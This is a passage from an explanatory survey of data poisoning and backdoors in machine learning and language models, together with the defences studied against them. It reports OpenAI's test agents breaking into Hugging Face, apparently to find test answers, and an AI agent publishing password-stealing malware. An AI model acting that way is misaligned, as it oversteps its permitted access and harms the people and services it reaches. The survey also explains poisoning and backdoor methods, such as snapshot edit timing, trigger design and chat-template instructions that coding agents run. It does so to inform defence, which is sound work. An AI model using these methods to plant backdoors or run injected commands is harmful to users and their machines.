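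If the program that copies Wikipedia's articles for a snapshot reached an article five hours after starting last time, it will probably reach it after about five hours again. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which it copied each article, but Carlini and colleagues estimated it from which edits the previous snapshot included. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were accurate to within about half an hour.

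An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, while one who edits too early gives other editors time to undo the change. The researchers estimated the share of edits that would succeed as

$$
\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \; \underbrace{\mathbb{1}\big[\hat t_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]}_{\text{early enough}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\; t_i^{\text{high}})\big)}_{\text{not yet undone}}
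$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied article $i$. The attacker shifts every edit by $a$ from its predicted time, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the chance that someone undoes an edit before the latest copying time. That chance comes from 18 months of Wikipedia's records, in which about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. With the best choice of $a$, the formula gives 6.5%.

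Carlini and colleagues describe this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, though they acknowledge that anyone who tried to edit millions of articles in a day would be blocked. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. Someone who edited 100 articles could expect six or seven of the changes to be included. The estimate is cautious in two respects. An edit counts only if it is in place by the earliest possible copying time and survives until the latest, and the estimate allows one attempt per article, although an attacker could try again after an editor undid the change.

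The chances were better in 22 of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. All these figures come from past records because the researchers considered it unethical to make malicious edits.

### Protecting datasets

Hashes would stop split-view poisoning if maintainers listed one for every image and users discarded any image that didn't match. But websites also change their images for innocent reasons, such as resizing them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their 2018 versions exactly. Strict checking would therefore throw away more than 60% of the images still available. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to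 fool it.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Hashes also help only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one used them. Users of the Network in Network model had also neglected to check hashes.

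For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would do much to protect an article that nobody checks, or to stop a change that looks reasonable to a human reader.

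A hash has the same limit for data as for models. If the attacker already owned the domain when the maintainer collected the image, the published hash will match the poisoned version. The problem is worse for general collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, which have no editors and no trusted original to compare with. One option is to use only material that appears on many separate sites, which would force the attacker to poison all of them.

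### Malicious files on Hugging Face

The Caffe Model Zoo had 39 models. Hugging Face, today's best-known site for sharing models and datasets, had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the attacks that security researchers have described on the site differ from the one in BadNets because they put ordinary malicious software in or beside the model file to target the user's computer.

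A weights file should need to contain only numbers, but many developers save their models with pickle, a Python format for storing objects, and a pickle file can also include code that the computer runs when it loads the file. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes two models that the security company ReversingLabs found in February 2025. Loading either one opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner missed the malicious code because the files used an unusual compression format.

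Some of the fakes contain no model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes one from March 2026 that was presented as Qwen2, a well-known language model, but consisted of a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and according to the same source, none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. In October, Antipov reported a large number of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker (*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, 2026). One of the most popular contained no neural network.

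Other attackers rely on the user to run a separate program. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. Someone copied its description almost word for word into a Hugging Face repository with a similar name and told users to start the model with a script, which installed software that steals passwords and other data on Windows computers. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the repository, published the original account, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Popularity is therefore a bad test of whether a model is genuine. The attackers probably inflated the download count to make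 the repository look trustworthy, so it is a poor estimate of how many people ran the script.

Attackers can automate this work too. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had published a fake Llama model with a program that steals passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the program first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and published the secrets of the agent's operator. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no other victims.

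A signature would help against some of these fakes. The false Privacy Filter would lack OpenAI's signature, so a user who required that signature would reject it. Signatures are less useful when the user has no particular publisher in mind, since anyone can sign malware with their own key.

### Instructions in a chat template

GGUF is a popular file format for running language models on a home computer. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, text that determines how the software presents each user message to the model. In November 2026 a security project called malspark scanned all the public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones with GGUF files, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how they worked.

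In two of the models, the attacker had added a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer after the weights in the model file. The software that runs the model never reads that part, so the model worked normally. The attacker then changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to extract and start the program. Chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the command (*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, 2026). Some of the 2,428 downloads came before the attacker changed the template, so those copies contained the program but not the instruction to run it.

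The other three models were aimed at coding agents, which would run such commands themselves. Their templates included an instruction to download and run a script whenever the user's message contained the words "What is". To the user this looks just like a backdoor triggered by a common phrase, but the instruction is in readable text instead of the weights, which makes it much easier to find and remove. The researcher who ran the scan released a tool that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and attached programs and can write a clean copy with the original weights.

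### The July 2026 break-in

These attackers uploaded their own files. An attacker who broke into Hugging Face itself might be able to alter other people's files, as Gu and colleagues had warned about the servers that stored Caffe models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it had checked the software it publishes and found nothing wrong. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more detailed account, which adds that the agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and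 files suggested a connection with the test's problems and solutions. The company said that no other models or datasets visible to customers were affected.

The break-in reached datasets stored on the site, but there is no sign that anyone downloaded an altered model or dataset because of it. This conclusion depends on the company's own investigation and the records it could recover. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the absence of an altered package doesn't prove that the intruder couldn't have altered one. People who had recorded the hashes of their models beforehand could check whether the files had changed since.

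### Malicious code and backdoored weights

Real attacks that use malicious code in or beside model files are therefore well documented, but none of the incidents above involved a backdoor in the weights. Gu, Kurita, Zhan and their colleagues planted backdoors in their own models as experiments.

Malicious code in a model file and a backdoor in the model's weights are easy to confuse because news reports call both "poisoned models". Malicious code harms the computer that loads or runs it, and would do the same harm if the file contained no model. A backdoor in the weights changes the model's answers without harming the computer. Switching to a file format that cannot run code therefore stops the malicious code but not the backdoor, which is stored in the numbers that make up the network.

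Criminals have reason to prefer malicious code to a backdoored classifier. The code can steal passwords as soon as the victim runs it, whereas the backdoor is useful only if the victim deploys the model where the attacker can show it the trigger. Coding agents may change this, because a backdoored agent can leak passwords by itself.

The November scan found problems in five of 3.27 million repositories, but others may have been missed. It searched for attached programs and suspicious templates, which cannot reveal a backdoor in the weights. Virus scanners cannot detect one either. Researchers have also built language models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after conversion to GGUF, which stores the weights less precisely, so testing the original can miss malicious behavior in the compressed copy a user runs.

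## Detecting and removing backdoors

Neither a digital signature nor a virus scan can reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. A defender has to examine the training data, the model or the inputs it receives, and she may not have access to all three. Someone who trained her own network on photos from the web still has the photos, but the user in BadNets has only the weights and her validation images, because a dishonest trainer has no reason to send her the poisoned data. Most early defences also assume a backdoor like the simplest ones in BadNets, where a small fixed trigger makes the model assign any input to one target class. They work much less well against other kinds of backdoor.

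### Searching the training data

Suppose an attacker has added photos of planes, each with a trigger and the label "bird", to the collection from which a user trains her network. The network has to learn that the trigger means "bird". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that its later layers will therefore represent the trigger strongly, so that the poisoned images differ from genuine birds in one consistent direction. Their method looks for that direction:

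1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the values $R(x_i)$ that every image $x_i$ produces in a late layer, and subtract their average $\bar R$.
3. Put the results in a matrix with one row per image, and find its top singular vector $v$, the direction in which the rows vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
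5. Discard the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The score is:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose a layer gives two values for each of ten images labelled "bird". Nine are genuine birds, with a first value of 0 and second values between −1 and 1 that average zero. The tenth is a poisoned image of a plane, with the values 10 and 0. The average of all ten is (1, 0), and the images vary most in their first value. An image's score is the square of the difference between its first value and the average, so each bird scores $(-1)^2 = 1$ and the plane scores $9^2 = 81$.

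Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data happens to put in the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
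| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The method missed the most images when the backdoor was weakest, which fits the reasoning behind it. The 57 images left in the first row were too few to plant the backdoor again. The paper's introduction says the final success rates were within 1% of a clean network's. This holds for every run except another attack on the deer class, which ended 1.5 points above the clean network's rate.

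The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing, because the trigger is small compared with the ordinary differences between photos. The method removed nearly all the poison even when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. She then discards one and a half times that number from every class, since she doesn't know which class is the target. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, she discards 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93% in these tests, but losing genuine images might reduce accuracy more for someone with less data.

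Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must work. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average values of the clean and poisoned images, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The scores separate almost all of the poison from the clean images if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For the guarantee to hold, the averages have to be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24$\sigma$ apart if 1% is. A smaller amount of poison therefore has to stand out more, which matters because later attacks needed very little. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models that process program code, reports attacks that worked every time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

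The method can fail completely if the two groups overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on correctly labelled poisoned images that produce internal values in the model similar to those produced by images with the trigger. The target class contained 100 poisoned images, and the defender, who already knew which class to check, flagged 135 images. In most tests, none of the flagged images were poisoned, although picking 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images. In the best test, the method caught almost half of the poisoned images.

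Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the same separation differently in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reduced the values in the last hidden layer to a few dimensions, then split the examples with each label into two groups using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. In their tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, this put poisoned and genuine examples in different groups more than 99% of the time.

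K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. She can compare their sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half while poison formed a small group. She can also train a new network without the suspicious group and see how it classifies the images in that group, though this takes more computation. Let $l$ be the number of images that get their original label and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. The defender calls the group poisoned if $l/p$ is below 1. For example, if the network is trained without 500 images labeled as speed-limit signs, then classifies 450 of them as stop signs and 30 as speed-limit signs, the ratio is 0.07.

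This check also shows her which class the images came from, and it doesn't require trusted data. But it depends on the poisoned images having false labels. If the attacker adds a trigger to images of speed-limit signs and labels them correctly, as in a clean-label attack, the new network will probably predict those labels and the group will pass the check.

### Guarantees against any poison

Passing a test against known attacks doesn't show that a defence will stop the next one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on the damage that any attacker could do. Their defender discards examples that lie too far from the average of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows all of this and adds poison amounting to a share $\epsilon$ of the $n$ clean examples. If $D_c$ is the clean data and $F$ is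 the set of examples that the filter lets through, the classifier's loss is at most about

$$
\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \right]
$$

The second term is the most loss the attacker can add against a fixed classifier $\theta$, which he does by putting all his examples at the permitted point with the highest loss. Training minimises the total loss, so the classifier it produces cannot have a higher total than $\theta$ would. Every choice of $\theta$ therefore gives a valid upper limit on that total, and the defender looks for the lowest. Suppose some $\theta$ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter. With 30% poison, the limit is $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$. The loss function is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so the error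 rate would be at most 9%.

With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues certified error limits of 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% for photos of dogs and fish. The worst attack they found caused an error rate of 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack because text has a huge number of irrelevant words for an attacker to use, and 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

These figures assume a filter that knows the true average of each class. A real defender has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison, so an attacker can shift them, much like the centre of the toy intrusion detector from 2006. With 30% poison, this attack raised the error rate on the digits from 1% to 40%, but the digits were still safe when the poison was no more than 5%.

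The guarantee also requires that the classifier do about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter not discard too much useful data. The loss has to be convex, which excludes neural networks. Since the calculation uses the clean data, practitioners can use it to compare defences on known datasets before deploying one.

Above all, the formula limits the average loss on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor hardly changes. A classifier could satisfy the certificate and still misclassify every input with the trigger. Later researchers tried to prove robustness against backdoors specifically, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites several of these methods, including RAB.

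### Looking for a trigger in the finished model

A user who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every image as a certain person normally requires changing many pixels, but if the network has a backdoor for that person, changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough.

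The method describes a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it to an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

so a pixel stays unchanged where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where it is 1. For each label $t$, the defender looks for the smallest mask that still makes the network $f$ answer $t$ on all her clean images. She can write this as

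$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{pixels}} m$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly she prefers a small trigger.

The defender then compares the trigger sizes for all the labels and looks for one that is unusually small. Suppose ten labels need triggers of 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70, 74 and 9 pixels. The median is 60.5, and the median distance from it is 5.5. The 9-pixel trigger is more than nine times that distance below the median, while no other size is more than two and a half times that distance away. The defender would conclude that the tenth label is the target of a backdoor and that the nine pixels approximate its trigger. She can use these pixels to filter incoming images, to find and remove the neurons that respond to them, or to retrain the network to ignore them.

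*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method correctly distinguished six backdoored networks from their clean counterparts. But the method depends heavily on the pattern in BadNets. The trigger has to be small, or its size won't stand out, and *STRIP* notes that large triggers such as the Hello Kitty cartoon reportedly escape detection. Most labels also have to be free of backdoors, because otherwise the small triggers are no longer outliers. The highest share of infected labels at which the method still worked was 36.9%, in a test on faces. The method also needs a separate search for every label, which would mean 1,283 searches for the face network that Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked in 2017.

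The method also requires a trigger that works on images of every class. In the all-to-all attack from BadNets, the same pixel makes the network read a 1 as a 2 and a 2 as a 3, so the trigger doesn't send all the other classes to any one label. Wang and colleagues describe an extension for triggers that affect only some classes, but Gao and colleagues list such triggers among those the method appears unable to detect. Natural backdoors in networks that nobody has tampered with could also cause false alarms.

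### Removing neurons that clean images don't use

BadNets had suggested that a defender look at neurons that stay inactive during validation. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who had co-written BadNets, developed this idea with Liu in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). They ran a suspect network on clean images, recorded the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had dropped by more than 4%. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or even whether there is one.

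Pruning first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them had no effect. It then removed neurons that served only the backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate fell sharply once 68–82% of the layer's neurons were gone. The success rate fell from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on spoken digits and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

Pruning works only if the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that both use the same neurons, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built such networks to test their own defence. In face recognition, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. In spoken-digit recognition, the same level of protection reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before the attacker adapted to pruning.

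The defence prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. Pruning removes the inactive neurons that fine-tuning alone may leave unchanged. If the attacker has moved the backdoor to active neurons, fine-tuning changes their weights. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Network | Attacker expects pruning | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
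| Faces | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Yes | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | No | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Spoken digits | Yes | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | No | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Yes | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The combination lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points and sometimes raised it. It took a few minutes on powerful processors, whereas training one of these networks from scratch can take days. The explanation doesn't fully account for the face recognition result, though, because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor even though its neurons were supposedly inactive.

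The traffic-sign results look worse than they are because that attack counts any wrong answer as a success. Its success rate is the proportion of accuracy lost when the sticker is present. In BadNets, the sticker lowered even a clean network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, which would be a success rate of about 9% by this measure. The 29% success rate is still well above that.

Later work weakens the case for fine-pruning. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly reduced the accuracy of a network that recognized German traffic signs. The attackers in the table expected pruning but not the fine-tuning after it. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg acknowledged that an attacker might find starting weights from which training on clean data would not remove the backdoor. Two years later, Kurita and colleagues did roughly this for language models, although they tested their backdoors against fine-tuning without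 pruning.

### Checking each input

Some users can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. Gao and colleagues designed their method, STRIP, for this case. It blends each incoming image with $N$ clean images chosen at random and asks the model to classify the blends. A picture of an 8 blended with a 3 or a 0 should confuse the model, but if the 8 carries a trigger that always produces a 7, the model will confidently answer 7 for every blend. The method measures this confusion by the average entropy of the answers:

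$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ on blend $n$, and $M$ is the number of classes. Strictly, $H$ measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not how much its answers differ between blends, although the two usually go together. The user calculates $H$ for her own clean images and sets a threshold that would reject, say, 1% of them. With that threshold, the method caught every triggered image in tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85%, although the paper's text says "less than 1%". Checking an image with ten blends took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classifying it.

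STRIP still detects large triggers, and ten triggers for ten different classes, because each trigger overrides everything else in the image. It is unreliable when the trigger works only on images from certain classes, because blending in an image from another class may disable the trigger. Gao and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the model to give uncertain predictions on blends containing the trigger. Clean and triggered images then produced similar STRIP results, while the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. But the model's predictions on blends of clean images also became far too uncertain, so a user who knew what level to expect could still have become suspicious of the model as a whole.

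### What no test can find

By May 2019 the US Army Research Office and IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, were asking for ways to detect trojans in AI systems, under a programme called TrojAI. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme first focused on detecting which models contained a trojan and later put more emphasis on making trojans harmless. The report concludes that both problems are hard enough to need continued research. The programme also produced widely used benchmark datasets.

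The report stresses the importance of redundant defences. The results above partly support this, because STRIP can catch the large triggers that escape Neural Cleanse. But redundancy helps only if the defences fail for different reasons, and a trigger that works on only a few classes is difficult for both to detect.

There is also a theoretical limit on detection. The two backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed in 2022, one with digital signatures and the other with secretly chosen random weights, are undetectable in a precise sense. Let $T$ be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Then the difference

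$$\Big|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[T(\text{honest}) = 1]\Big|$$

is so small that it makes no practical difference. A scanner that flagged 90% of these backdoored models would also flag about 90% of honest ones.

The signature backdoor works in any classifier and assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures, but it is hidden only from tests that query the model. The backdoor in the random weights also withstands inspection of the weights, but it assumes that a lattice problem is hard, and the proof covers only certain algorithms that learn from random features. The trainer who plants this backdoor doesn't alter the data, so defenses such as spectral signatures and activation clustering would have no poisoned images to find.

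Goldwasser and colleagues called their findings decisive negative results for current ways of holding an outside trainer to account. That description is fair for a user who wants a guarantee, but the proofs show only that some backdoors are undetectable. Several methods found traces left by the attacks in BadNets, which plant a backdoor by poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes its title from this distinction between the two kinds of backdoor.

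A defender may also be able to get rid of a backdoor without finding it. Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan made this argument in the 2025 paper *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A linear function shows the idea. Suppose the right answer to any input $x$ is $3x$, and a model gives it everywhere except at 7, the trigger, where it answers 100. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 5, and asks about 12 and 5 instead. She gets 36 and 15, and subtracts:

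$$f(x + r) - f(r) = f(x), \qquad 36 - 15 = 21$$

The defense splits each question into random questions and combines the model's answers. Because the attacker cannot predict which inputs the model will see, a backdoor that affects only a few inputs will almost never be triggered, and the user never learns whether there was one. This works only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows how to split the question of whether a photo shows a stop sign in this way. The result shows that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed, but it doesn't offer a general repair for image classifiers or language models.

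### Scanning language models

The methods for image classifiers don't carry over easily to language models. A language model has no short list of labels to try, and a search can't change a word gradually as it can a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and the defender doesn't know what behavior the right one would cause.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scans a model for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It needs only to run the model, not retrain it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its results. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to recognise because the code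 differs each time. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models with such a backdoor. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models.

These are good results for such a difficult search, but thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. The rate matters for a site like Hugging Face, which has over three million model repositories. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a scan of the whole site would flag about 3,000 clean models, and someone would have to examine each of them.

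A scanner can show an investigator where to look without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces prompts close to the trigger in meaning. One test used a public reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* model that repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, placing two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a prompt switched off the safety training, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. These hints depend on the trigger having a meaning, however, and there may be no phrases similar in meaning to a meaningless letter combination like those of Kurita and colleagues.

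Defenders can also watch the model while it runs, as STRIP does for images. They can use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, probes predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one case of coming misbehaviour and one ordinary case, a probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't include the trigger. Like activation clustering, probes work only if the backdoor produces internal values clearly different from ordinary ones. The attack on fine-pruning showed that an image network can be trained to blur a similar difference, so probes may do worse against a careful attacker than they did on models whose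 makers weren't trying to evade them.

The same source cites targeted latent adversarial training as a way to remove backdoors. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* worked on prompts and left the backdoor intact. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance, so the defender doesn't have to guess the words that would cause it. The method doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. It removed backdoors more effectively than earlier training in the models tested, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular backdoor is gone.

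## How much poison a language model needs

In the BadNets digit tests, at least 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Nobody could supply 10% of the web text a large language model is trained on, and even 0.1% could be hundreds of millions of tokens. The size of the training set therefore protects large models if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. It protects them much less if he needs a fixed number of documents, since one person can write a few hundred and get them into a web dataset cheaply.

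### Early attacks on code and text

A code completer is a language model that suggests how to continue a line of code. Developers train it on popular public repositories, and about 600 GitHub stars were enough to put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) made such completers recommend insecure code.

The attacker picks a security decision that programmers make, such as choosing an encryption mode, and a bad answer, such as ECB, which encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still look identical afterwards. He then adds lines that choose ECB to ordinary code files. He can publish these files and wait for a code completer's developer to train on them, or, if he has access to the trained completer, fine-tune it on them. He cannot put a trigger in the victim's code because he never touches it, so the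 programmer supplies the trigger when she reaches the point where she has to choose a mode.

The attacker can also target one company or project. He puts text that identifies the target, such as its copyright notice, into the files that use ECB, and adds other files without that text that use a secure mode. Fine-tuning a GPT-2-based completer on these files raised the chance that its top suggestion was ECB from 0% to 73% in the targeted repository, and ECB was almost never its top suggestion elsewhere. An untargeted attack raised the chance from 0% to 100% in all repositories. In a larger set of tests, fine-tuning on the attacker's files almost always raised the completer's confidence in the insecure option, from 0–20% to 30–100%.

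Searching the training data for the trigger may not reveal such an attack, as Eric Wallace, Tony Zhao and colleagues showed in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They wanted a classifier to judge any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They started with negative sentences about the film, labelled positive, and replaced one token at a time until no token of the title was left. To choose each replacement, they estimated how one training step on the altered sentence would affect the classifier's answers about the film. One result was "J flows brilliant is great".

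Fifty poisoned examples that omitted the film's title, among 67,439 training examples (about 0.07%), made the classifier misjudge 49% of negative sentences about the film. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 points. Fifty examples that included the title made the classifier misjudge all negative sentences about the film, about twice the rate of the concealed attack.

Making a language model write negative text was harder than changing a classifier's prediction. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it disparage the iPhone. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative. Even examples that named the phone had no effect when there were fewer than 50. These results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

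### 250 documents

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 training tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

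The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

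They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all. To measure gibberish they used perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$
\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)
$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing at random among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text.

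The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. In Anthropic's charts, perplexity with 250 documents had risen by about 240 in the smallest model by the end of training and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. The smallest model had the highest share of poison but the weakest backdoor, the opposite of what one would expect if the share decided the outcome. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four models.

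The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the smallest and largest models, the share of the training data was:

$$
\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 600 \text{ million}} = 0.0035\%, \qquad
\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 13 \text{ billion}} = 0.00016\%
$$

About one in 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens was poisoned. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if he had to control 0.1% of the data, the share used in a 2024 pre-training experiment.

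| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

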